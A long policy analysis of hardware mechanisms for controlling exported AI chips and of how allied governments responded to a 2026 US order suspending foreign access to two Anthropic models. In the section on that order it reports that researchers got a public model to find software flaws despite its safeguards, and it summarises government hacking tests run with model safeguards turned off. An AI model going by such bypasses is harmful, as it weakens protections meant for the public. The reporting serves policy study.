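A control inside the chip that could shut it down would give Washington more leverage than an export licence, provided buyers believed that Washington might use it. When Washington refuses a licence, the buyer gets no new chips, but the chips already in its data centres keep running. A built-in control could stop those too, which would leave the buyer's government weeks instead of years to respond. In 2026 such a control was still a research proposal. The tracking tools that Nvidia has introduced, and that Congress was close to writing into law, report where chips are but cannot switch them off.

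### A refused licence and an expired permit

Suppose a country has bought AI chips at a steady rate and now has 100,000. Each chip lasts five years, so 20,000 wear out every year. If Washington then refuses all new licences, the country still has 80,000 working chips after one year and 60,000 after two.

Suppose each chip also needs a digital permit, which an American authority renews every 90 days. If Washington renews the permits one last time and then stops, the chips run normally for 90 days and then all shut down.

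| Time since refusal | Working chips, new licences refused | Working chips, permits also withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | About 95,000 | About 95,000 |
| 91 days | About 95,000 | 0 |
| 1 year | 80,000 | 0 |
| 2 years | 60,000 | 0 |
| 5 years | 0 | 0 |

If another supplier could replace the whole fleet after two years, the refused licences would deprive the country of a fifth of the computing it needed in the meantime, a loss it could probably manage by postponing some work. The lapsed permits would deprive it of 88 per cent, too much for any government to manage by rationing.

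A dispute can begin at any point in a permit's term, so a buyer with a 90-day permit would have 45 days left on average, and could have anywhere from a day or two to the full 90. A two-year permit would leave it a year on average. A five-year permit would last as long as the chip and add nothing to Washington's existing leverage. Some designs count operations instead of days, so a buyer that cut its use to a quarter could make a 90-day allowance last nearly a year.

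A fast cut-off would also make chips a stronger threat, because chip restrictions otherwise take longer to hurt than tariffs. President Trump threatened European governments with chip restrictions once and then went back to tariffs. If chips ran on 90-day permits, refusing to renew one could do damage within a single round of trade talks.

But a more damaging threat isn't always more believable. Suppose there is a one-in-two chance that the United States refuses licences, and that the buyer would then lose 20 units and the United States 5. Under the earlier bargaining formula, 50 − *p*(*a* − *u*)/2, the buyer gets 46.25 units. Now suppose that the buyer would lose 60 units if its installed chips were shut down. The United States would lose 15, because other governments would see the shutdown and buy fewer American chips. At the same one-in-two chance, the buyer would get only 38.75. If both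 governments put the chance of a shutdown at one in six, however, the buyer would get 46.25, the same as with the licence.

The chance may be lower because turning off computers that a foreign hospital or bank is using is a far more hostile act than leaving an application unanswered. On the other hand, a permit expires by itself, so an official could cause the shutdown by doing nothing, much as G42's licence exemption will lapse in April 2027 unless BIS acts. If each permit named a particular chip, Washington could also stop an Emirati company's chips while renewing permits for Microsoft's in the same country, which would reduce the American loss.

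### Checking a chip's location

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed hardware-enabled mechanisms by how close they are to use, and finds that those built to enforce rules inside the chip are among the least mature. Location checks are much further along.

In a signal-delay check, a trusted server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result. The server checks the signature to confirm that this particular chip replied, and measures how long the exchange took.

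Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server within 10 milliseconds of the server's request, the signal has travelled at most about 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because internet traffic often takes an indirect route. Using several servers can narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

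Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it may not distinguish a data centre in Johor from one across the strait in Singapore. The method also can't show who is using the chip.

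A location check shows where a chip is but does not disable it. The chip holds its own secret key, but the manufacturer normally keeps the records that match keys to chips, so a buyer's government would need the manufacturer's help to run its own checks.

### Reporting how chips are used

Data-centre operators already collect information on their chips to find faults and plan capacity. In Nvidia's version, called Fleet Intelligence, the customer installs a small program on each server. The program sends data from the chips to an online service that Nvidia runs, where the customer can see its whole fleet. Nvidia's servers also check cryptographically that nobody has tampered with the chips' software.

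Ansari describes classifiers that recognised AI training from usage data, such as power consumption and network traffic, with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. The operators were cooperating, however, and no one has systematically tested the classifiers against users trying to disguise their work.

Usage reports can help an American negotiator estimate how much the buyer would lose if a licence were refused, although they cannot stop a chip from working. A country whose chips run day and night has no spare capacity, while one that uses a third of its capacity could manage for years without new deliveries. Washington may not see the utilisation figures, depending on who receives the reports. The buyer could withhold them and offer only a yes-or-no answer about whether chips have been diverted.

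A stricter form of reporting would count every operation inside the chip and prevent the owner from altering the count. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power, but they were designed for finding faults and are the weakest option against an owner determined to cheat. Ansari classes tamper-resistant metering as still needing research, and cites an assessment that no working prototype exists.

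### Limiting clusters

Training a leading model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. A mechanism that restricts this exchange can therefore prevent large-scale training while leaving each chip usable for smaller jobs.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests encrypting the links between chips. In such a design, two chips would identify themselves to each other before exchanging data, and each would refuse the connection if the other did not belong to an approved group or if the group was full. An outside chip could not join because it would lack the keys to read the traffic. The system would reveal which chips are working together, and could block the links between them without turning the chips off. Whoever approved the groups, probably the manufacturer acting on government instructions, would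 hold the important keys.

The Commerce Department's draft rule of early 2026, since withdrawn, contained a simpler version. Alper and Nellis reported that it would have let buyers purchase fewer than 1,000 chips without a licence if they met a software requirement.

The term had a clear security purpose, because a smuggler could otherwise assemble a large cluster from many small orders that needed no licence. But it would also have limited what an honest buyer could do with chips it owned. A small country with 900 chips at each of three universities could not have combined them to train a model in its own language. To combine them later, it would presumably have had to ask Washington for a licence, and it would have had less computing power to use while it waited.

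### Permits that expire

The 90-day permit in the example is a form of what O'Gara and colleagues call offline licensing. One design, by the researcher James Petrie, works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer stores a public key permanently in the chip. A permit authority keeps the matching private key.
2. The chip generates a random number, and its owner sends this to the authority.
3. The authority signs a permit containing the number and an allowance of computation. The number prevents the owner from using an old permit again.
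4. The chip checks the signature and adds the allowance.
5. The allowance falls as the chip works. When it reaches zero, essential circuits stop until a new permit arrives.

The owner can deliver the permit as a file, so the chip doesn't need a permanent internet connection. If no permit arrives, the chip will stop without a shut-down signal from the authority.

Petrie proposes repeating the permit check in about 10,000 small blocks across the chip, which makes it harder to remove. According to Ansari, each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100.

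A permit authority might learn nothing about where a chip is, who owns it or what it is used for. Permits could therefore be the hardware control that reveals the least about a buyer while giving the seller the most power over that buyer. A government that judges hardware controls mainly by their effect on privacy would overlook that power.

Such permits are still years away. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip metering and controls, and that another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. Even a project that began in early 2027 would not give Washington control over most installed chips until the early 2030s.

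| Mechanism | What it reveals | What it can stop | Who holds the important keys | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Rough location and identity of the chip | Nothing | The chip, with records at the manufacturer | In products |
| Usage report | Activity, power use and faults | Nothing | The manufacturer, for integrity checks | In products; tamper-resistant metering needs research |
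| Cluster limit | Which chips are linked | Large clusters | Whoever approves the links | Proposal; software version in a withdrawn draft rule |
| Expiring permit | Possibly only that the chip is in use | The whole chip | The permit authority | Proposal |

### Nvidia's position

Nvidia accepts tracking but rejects remote shut-off. In 2025 it presented Fleet Intelligence as an optional service and said that the software "cannot modify GPU configurations or underlying operations" (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI). The company stressed that it could not use the software to disable a chip. TechSpot describes this as an attempt to head off fears of a kill switch.

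The software soon became less optional. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) relayed a report that cloud companies in the region had to join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence at all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States, but it gave no start date. The tool already monitored more than 100,000 chips, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it assesses their location partly from communication delays.

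Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned and been reinstated earlier in the month of the announcement, amid an investigation into smuggling by a customer, Megaspeed. He was also about to testify to Congress. At the hearing he acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia chips were reaching China illegally.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions that "of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. If Foster's account is right, governments should be cautious about industry claims that a control can't be built.

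The new requirement affects a buyer in much the same way whether the company or the government imposes it. A Malaysian cloud company that refuses the software might lose its supply of Nvidia chips. The data go to an American company, and Faisal (2026) notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the software can track processors for US government audits. Washington therefore gains information about foreign data centres without having to negotiate with their host governments.

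### The Chip Security Act

Congress has changed the Chip Security Act a good deal since Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. Cotton's version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip sold abroad. The department would then study further mechanisms, including ways to check what a chip was working on and to change how illegally acquired chips functioned. Their permitted purposes included "any national security or foreign policy objective" that the Commerce Secretary thought appropriate. The department would have to require any mechanism it judged suitable.

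The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a redraft from two months later, doubled the first deadline to a year. It added a clause about kill switches and geofencing (which stops a chip working outside a set area) and let exporters use inspections or company certifications instead of signals from the chip. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version 42–0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

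In June Representative Bill Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. This text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), no longer mentions checking workloads or changing how chips function. It also requires the department to consider how its rules could work in countries with strict data-protection laws, which would matter to EU governments.

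Several provisions in the June text still leave room for bargaining. The secretary could require different mechanisms for different regions and companies, taking account of "foreign policy objectives" as well as the risk of diversion. Washington might accept a yearly certificate from an operator in one country and demand frequent location signals in another, then offer to relax that demand in return for something else. Certificates would be easiest for American companies and their subsidiaries, since the secretary would have to judge a foreign operator reliable before it could supply them.

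The clause on kill switches is also limited, because it does not forbid the secretary to require one. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), from an advocacy group that supports the bill, described the version before the committee in March as ensuring that the mechanisms do not affect how chips function. The June text provides only that nothing in it "may be construed to direct" the secretary to require a kill switch, which removes a possible duty to impose one. Another clause leaves the secretary's other export-control powers untouched, so any power that the department already has to make a shut-off feature a licence condition would remain.

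The department could also keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip. Some buyers' governments might welcome the record if they could see it, including Malaysia's, which has asked Washington for similar information. But the June text does not require the department to share it with anyone abroad.

On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bill needed to be included in the defence bill. By 9 December it was in the House's final version, which was not yet law, but Congress was expected to pass the package within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The previous year, Nvidia had successfully lobbied, with White House support, to remove a different chip measure from the annual defence bill.

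If the final law keeps the June timetable, the basic requirement will apply by about the end of 2027. The department would have two years from enactment to study stronger mechanisms, and then up to two more to impose them. Rehman considers these deadlines far too long, fearing that AI could become catastrophically dangerous before then. A buyer's government could use that time to negotiate limits before the stronger controls take effect.

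### Could tracking lead to fewer controls, or to stronger ones?

O'Gara and colleagues agree with the Chip Security Act's supporters that tracking could spare honest buyers from export controls when smugglers use their country. But they accept that officials might need to be extremely confident in the technology before removing existing controls, and would probably want other safeguards. They therefore think tracking is more likely to prevent new controls than to end existing ones.

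Events in November 2026 give this argument little support so far. BIS imposed licence requirements on Malaysia and four other countries while Nvidia was already tracking more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia's wider requirement was added on top of those licences. This isn't a fair test, because the software had been voluntary and a smuggler was unlikely to have used it. A better test will be possible once operators in the five countries have used the software for a year or two. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt the tool if it helped customers to get approval. If approvals don't become easier, buyers will have accepted the tracking and will still need licences.

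The June text doesn't guarantee them anything better, although it calls for the Commerce Department to provide any recommendations it has for making controls more flexible for chips with security mechanisms.

The opposing worry is that a feature that only reports a chip's location will become the basis for one that enforces rules, since the same proof of location could determine whether the chip runs. O'Gara and colleagues argue that tracking could spare third countries from controls, but in the same passage they also mention deactivating chips that turn up in countries under export controls.

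Cotton's original bill is the best evidence that American lawmakers have considered this step. It treated location checks as "primary" requirements and planned for "secondary" ones, listing changes to a chip's functions among the subjects to study. Later drafts dropped that subject, and the clause on kill switches appeared within two months. The idea therefore has support in Congress, but it met enough resistance that its sponsors retreated.

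More companies must now use Nvidia's software, but there is no sign that Nvidia has made it able to disable chips. A buyer should watch for both kinds of change, because wider reporting requirements give Washington more information, and a new ability to disable chips would change what the buyer loses if talks fail.

Technical limits also affect how quickly tracking could become a shut-off. Strong enforcement would take new hardware, so chips bought in 2027 would probably reach the end of their lives without it. Weaker restrictions could come sooner, because the counters in existing chips could enforce a maximum set by a licence if some logic were added. The greater risk may come with the next generation of chips. A government that has accepted tracking for five years and needs to replace its whole fleet will be in a poor position to object to an extra feature in the new chips.

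A shut-off could affect negotiations even if it were never used. If a buyer's ministers saw a one-in-twenty chance that Washington would disable their chips in a dispute, they would get 48.875 units in the example above, instead of 50. They would concede a little without being threatened, and Washington could truthfully say it had never switched off an ally's chips.

### Ways to protect the buyer

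A buyer could ask to share control of the keys. Cryptography allows a chip to require signatures from several parties before it accepts a permit, and the required combination of signatures determines who has leverage.

| Signatures needed to renew a permit | Can Washington stop the chips alone? | Can the buyer keep diverted chips running alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Washington's | Yes | No |
| Both governments' | Yes | No |
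| Either government's | No | Yes |
| Any two from Washington, the buyer and an independent body | No | No |

Requiring both governments to sign each permit gives the buyer only the power to stop its own chips. Letting either government renew the permits would protect the buyer fully, but it would make them useless against a government that tolerated smuggling. Having an independent body decide is the most balanced arrangement, because Washington would have to persuade that body that the buyer had broken the rules.

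Suppose there is a one-in-two chance that Washington would want to disable the chips if tax talks failed, and a one-in-ten chance that the independent body would agree. Requiring the body's agreement then cuts the chance of a shutdown from one in two to one in twenty, and raises the buyer's share from 38.75 to 48.875. It would be hard to find a body that both sides trust. The body would also need a rule for cases it can't decide in time, since a permit that lapses during a long inquiry would hurt the buyer as much as a refusal.

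Shared keys would protect only chips already installed. Washington could still refuse a licence for new ones and could require the manufacturer to use different keys in the next model.

A manufacturer can ease fears of hidden functions by publishing the design of its security circuits, so that a buyer's engineers can look for an undeclared shut-off. Two open designs for such circuits exist, OpenTitan and Caliptra. Nvidia has also published the code of the program that customers install for Fleet Intelligence. But a buyer must still confirm that the chips it receives match the published design, perhaps by taking some apart. Publishing the design also doesn't prevent the use of a shut-off that the manufacturer has declared.

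Limits fixed in the hardware could offer a firmer guarantee than a promise in a treaty or licence, because they would last as long as the chip and would not depend on future officials. A manufacturer could build a chip whose location circuits have no connection to the circuits that run it, so no later update could turn tracking into a shut-off. If both governments wanted some enforcement, the chip could be built to keep running at half its normal speed without a permit, or to reject any permit shorter than two years.

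American officials may dislike such limits for the same reason. O'Gara and colleagues say one advantage of hardware-enabled mechanisms is that they create "optionality" for policymakers, who can't yet know what they will need to control. That flexibility makes it harder for a buyer to know what it is agreeing to, because Washington could later change the rules inside the chip and use the mechanism for a purpose the buyer was never told about.

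A proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, is meant to keep some of that freedom. Petrie and his co-authors would place a second, smaller processor beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure designed to resist tampering. All instructions and data going to or from the AI chip would pass through this "guarantee processor", which could count operations and enforce agreed rules. They recommend open designs for its security circuits.

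A guarantee processor could limit the information that leaves the data centre. It might confirm that a chip had stayed within a computing limit without revealing the model or the data. Its effect on leverage would depend on who could change its rules. If Washington could change them alone, the buyer would be as exposed as under a 90-day permit, and perhaps more so, because a single update could add a restriction the two sides had never discussed. If every change needed both governments' consent, Washington could not add a restriction on its own during a trade dispute, but the buyer could also block a change needed for security.

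The engineering is unfinished. Ansari points out that putting all the enforcement in one processor makes it easier to protect but creates a single point of failure, and that no published work shows how much the constant checking would slow the AI chip.

Ansari also questions whether governance hardware needs to be impossible to defeat, and suggests that it should make tampering visible instead, as the seals and cameras of international nuclear inspectors do. Under that standard, a buyer could give Washington good evidence that it hasn't diverted its chips and still refuse a remote shut-off. If a seal broke or a chip stopped responding, inspectors could visit, and Washington could hold back the next shipment while they investigated. The buyer would have time to explain, and its other chips would keep running.

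## Can allied governments find alternatives to US-controlled compute?

Allied and partner governments can, within months, replace much of what an American AI model does, but they cannot yet buy large numbers of advanced chips from anyone outside Washington's reach. A condition does little to constrain a buyer that can go elsewhere, so conditions on models should be easier to escape than conditions on chips. The US Commerce Department inadvertently tested this in June 2026, when it cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models for 18 days. Although the order covered models rather than chips, it showed how Washington might treat its allies when it withdraws AI technology in a hurry.

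### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days earlier. Fable was the public version and had strong safeguards. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations working on defensive cybersecurity could use it, through Project Glasswing. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards. US officials considered this a serious security risk, but Anthropic replied that weaker public models could find the same flaws.

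The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, including Fable 5, for "any foreign national". According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees and made no exception for allies. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so the company switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

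The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction, without first publishing a rule or inviting comments. BIS had already used such letters to block chip sales to China. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the department's letter the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

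The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet applied it to foreigners from every country. It also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies. Neither the rule nor the law settles whether using a model counts as an export. A user in Paris who sends a question gets an answer but never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

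The government could argue that foreigners might copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. According to the Harvard essay, this argument would probably not be enough, because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners in the United States exempt compiled programs, even though experts can reverse-engineer them. A company sued over the order on 23 June, and the department withdrew it a week later. Allied users had lost access within hours of the order, so even a strong legal case would have come too late to prevent that.

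The publicly known concessions to Washington came from Anthropic, not from any foreign government. The company trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also promised officials earlier access to future models, and computing power for testing and research. The department let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide the next day, but most foreign organisations still could not use Mythos.

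The episode suggests that an ally can lose access without having done anything wrong. It is poor evidence that Washington uses AI access to extract concessions from allies, since Washington appears to have asked them for nothing. In the earlier bargaining example, where a cut-off would make the buyer lose 20 units and the United States lose 5, the buyer gets 49.25 units if both sides put the chance of a cut-off at one in ten. If the June order persuaded them that the chance was one in five, the buyer would get 48.5. But the buyer would also lose less from a cut-off that lasted under three weeks than from a permanent one.

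### How governments responded

Britain had the best claim to an exemption. Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access to an early version of Mythos in April, and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was the only one outside the United States (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The institute had also tested Fable's safeguards before its release. The suspension stopped that work, as one researcher complained to The Stack, so British experts could no longer help fix the kind of weakness that had alarmed the US government.

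The British government spent the following weekend asking the White House for an exemption. A source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. On 16 June, when members of the House of Lords asked about the suspension, the minister pointed to £1.6 billion that the government had already announced for British AI companies and hardware, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

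Canada and the European Union had also made their main plans before the order. Canada's national AI strategy, published the week before, promised new alliances and more choice of AI tools. Fortune (2026) reports that Prime Minister Mark Carney said on 14 June that nobody had done anything wrong, but "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this". The European Commission proposed its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes a target of €422 billion in investment over ten years, but the Commission had not yet confirmed the financing. Only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard.

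France acted faster. On 16 June its prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that France would adopt a model based on technology from Mistral, a French AI company (Kim, 2026, *Mythos Export Controls?*). Officials can hardly have chosen a supplier in four days, so the suspension probably affected the timing of the announcement more than the decision. President Emmanuel Macron also sought a way around the ban. At that week's G7 summit, leaders discussed letting "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models. Diplomats told Rose, Rinke and Payne of Reuters that the partners might be countries or companies, and said they did not expect a statement on the idea.

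Japan's government and some of its banks had obtained an earlier version of Mythos by 5 June. On 14 July, the Cabinet Office called on the country, in *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), to avoid "excessive dependence on any particular country or company" and to strengthen its "negotiating power". The main reason given for replacing the first plan after only seven months was agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves, so the second plan was not simply a response to the US government.

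India came closest to a negotiated guarantee. Its officials raised the suspension with the Americans at a Pax Silica alliance summit in late June. The headlines collected in the OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026) differ on what India got. Several reported an American assurance against sudden cut-offs, others said India was still seeking one, and the *Times of India* attributed the promise to the Indian government.

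If there was an assurance, it did not cover everything India wanted. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reports that India regained Fable on 1 July, when everyone else did, but was still asking for Mythos. Meanwhile, India's IT ministry had begun testing critical software with other models, which the ministry's most senior official rated 60 to 70 per cent as capable. Nikhil Narendran, a lawyer at the firm Trilegal, told Gupta that India "should not settle for discretionary access" and should ask for the same treatment as allies. Britain's experience suggests that such treatment might not have helped in June.

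| Government | Already under way | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Britain (NATO ally) | £1.6 billion for AI companies and hardware | Asked for an exemption and did not get one |
| Canada (NATO ally) | National AI strategy | Carney called for more suppliers |
| EU (no defence treaty of its own) | Proposed sovereignty package | France announced a Mistral-based model |
| Japan (treaty ally) | First AI plan; access to an early Mythos | Second plan, with less dependence as an aim |
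| India (partner) | National AI programme | Reported American assurance; tests with other models |

The suspension led to little new spending or law in its first two months, and no binding guarantee of access seems to have become public. Laws and budgets usually take longer than that, so this may reflect the speed of government more than how seriously ministers took the warning. But Washington also removed much of the pressure to negotiate better terms when it restored Fable to every country at once.

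### Open-weight models

The quickest replacement for a suspended model is an open-weight one, whose developer publishes the weights so that anyone with enough chips can run a copy. No government can switch those copies off remotely. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the American order. The Daiwa Institute of Research (2026) reports that some experts thought it matched Mythos in cybersecurity, and suggests that competition from China may have helped persuade Washington to end the suspension.

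However, Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, was worse at hacking than the best American models in tests by the British and American governments in July. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models did so in six or seven. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller difference.

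Chinese open-weight models seem to be only a short time behind the best American ones in general ability. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts described them as "only months behind" when asking Washington to lift the June order. The signatories were arguing that the order did more harm than good, so they had a reason to stress how close the competition was. A delay of a few months hardly matters to a government that wants to translate documents or check computer logs, but it matters much more to a cyber-defence agency whose opponents may have the newest model.

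Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country could run open-weight models for its government and critical infrastructure for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting a model to a national language would cost less than $10 million. A government that already has suitable chips could probably do this within months. The developer of Kimi K3 recommends running it on at least 64 linked chips, which is a small number for a data centre but too many for most hospitals or local councils.

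Open-weight models still need chips, and most of those chips are American. New versions would also depend largely on Chinese developers, whom Beijing could tell to stop publishing. In July 2026 the press reported that Washington, too, was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store their own copies of the weights, which would keep working but gradually fall behind newer models.

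A buyer may also have promised Washington that it would avoid Chinese technology in return for chips. Jaspreet Bindra, an Indian technology adviser, warned in Gupta's article that Washington might see wide use of Chinese models as a geopolitical signal. If so, using those models to prepare for one kind of cut-off could make another kind more likely. European governments have Mistral as an alternative, but its models are behind the leading American ones.

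### Publicly owned data centres with American chips

Governments have spent far more on data centres than on models. In February 2026 India had 38,000 AI chips in its public programme and announced 20,000 more, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India's AI Moment* (2026). Britain has committed £2 billion to increasing its public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, and by early 2026 that capacity had grown about tenfold in a year.

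These programmes are small by the standards of the largest AI companies. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion and its electricity demand at 130 to 180 megawatts. Isambard-AI, Britain's main public AI supercomputer, uses about 5 megawatts. Time is an obstacle as well as money. Just Security reports that connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE before the war with Iran, and about two years in the United States.

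Public ownership of compute protects a government from some cut-offs but not others. A ministry running its own copy of an open-weight model would have kept working through the June cut-off. If Washington refused export licences, the ministry could keep using its chips but could not replace them when they wore out. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that about 70 per cent of national AI projects had a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners were American. It concluded that a national data centre mostly shifts a country's dependence from American cloud services to other American technology.

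A public data centre can still give a government more time, because the government decides who uses it. In the earlier example, a country had 100,000 chips and lost 20,000 a year after Washington refused new licences. If its essential services need 30,000 chips, they could run normally for three and a half years, provided the government could take capacity away from other users. That would be harder if the chips belonged to American cloud companies with their own customers. Britain's plans may leave it in that position. *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3*, from informationmatters, reports that the government wants a broker to assemble its national AI computing resource from existing clouds, most of them American.

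### Pooled regional capacity

Several countries can share a data centre that none of them could afford alone. The EU's InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion, partly for planned "gigafactories". Five gigafactories with about 100,000 chips each would together have fewer chips than Colossus 2, a single American site with about 550,000. European industry also pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry, which makes training more expensive. The Commission's June package would triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years if governments and investors fund it.

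The gigafactories will import their chips, and the EU has pledged to buy $40 billion of them from American companies. Sharing the gigafactories might still improve the members' negotiating position. If the US punished Spain over a tax by refusing chips for a site that Spain shared with nine other countries, it would start a dispute with all ten. The other nine would have a reason to defend Spain, but also to press it to drop the tax.

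Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, responded to the June suspension by proposing a wider group that would include Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Its members would have to agree on how to divide computing power during a shortage and what to do if one member accepted American conditions that the others had rejected. Smaller partnerships avoid some of these problems. In 2026 the UAE paid for a supercomputer in India, but it runs on American chips, so the US government has a say in the project.

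### Domestic chip design

Britain's £1.1 billion hardware plan includes a £750 million national supercomputer for 2030. It also includes up to £400 million to buy new types of AI chip, and ministers hope British start-ups will supply many of them. British chips could do well at particular jobs, such as running a finished model cheaply, but a start-up would still need a factory to make them. If it used one of the advanced factories in Taiwan, the foreign direct product rule could give Washington authority over a powerful chip, even if the start-up had designed it in Britain for a British ministry.

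British and Japanese officials aim instead to make something other countries need. The minister told the Lords that sovereignty meant "building leverage over key parts of the value chain". Japan's plan calls this "strategic indispensability" and lists semiconductor materials and manufacturing equipment among the country's strengths. The Dutch company ASML is already in this position, because chipmakers everywhere need its machines.

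In the bargaining formula, this strategy raises the American loss from a cut-off instead of lowering the buyer's. In the earlier example, a buyer that halved its own loss by finding other suppliers raised its share from 42.5 units to 47.5. It would get the same share if it instead raised the American loss from 5 units to 15 by withholding a product that American chip companies needed.

For a country with a strong specialist industry, threatening to withhold that industry's exports may be much cheaper than replacing Nvidia. But few countries have a company like ASML, and using such a company for leverage would hurt its sales. The threat also works only if the government controls the exports. The Dutch government's control is incomplete because the Netherlands is a US ally and has often faced American pressure over what ASML sells to China.

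### Chinese chips

China is the only country besides the United States with a large AI chip industry. AEI, a Washington think tank, cites reports that a Chinese developer used Chinese-made chips to train a model released in June 2026, and that the model might match Mythos in cybersecurity. If the reports are right, Chinese chips are good enough to train advanced models. The reports do not show that China could supply other countries in addition to itself.

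The public figures on supply are old. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most of them in China. The UAE's preliminary deal covers 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, and those chips are more powerful than Huawei's. Kessler had an interest in presenting American controls as effective. Chinese production has probably grown since he testified, but so has Chinese demand.

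In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break US export rules, because they were probably made with American technology. A company that bought them might lose access to Nvidia's chips. Buyers such as G42 have already removed their Huawei equipment, and reinstalling it would be expensive and conspicuous. Chinese chips are therefore a more useful alternative for a government that has already lost American supplies than for one trying to keep them.

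| Alternative | Cost | Delay | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars for essential users | Months, with chips in place | Chips; mostly Chinese developers |
| Public data centres | $3–5 billion for 100,000 chips | About two years for 100 megawatts | American replacement chips |
| Pooled regional capacity | €200 billion target for InvestAI | Five to seven years to triple EU capacity | American chips; agreement among members |
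| Domestic chip design | £1.1 billion for Britain's hardware plan | British supercomputer due in 2030 | Taiwanese factories; American tools |
| Chinese chips | No reliable export price | Depends on spare Chinese production | Beijing; possible American penalties |

### Woodward and Rogoyski's layered strategy

Woodward and Rogoyski do not expect any one of these alternatives to be enough, so they recommend several protections. Governments should negotiate guarantees of access, run models at home for essential services, keep open-weight models in reserve and share larger facilities with their neighbours. They should also train specialists and maintain basic cybersecurity, because most attackers still get in through old weaknesses such as unpatched software. Important organisations should have at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and an open-weight model that they regularly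 practise switching to.

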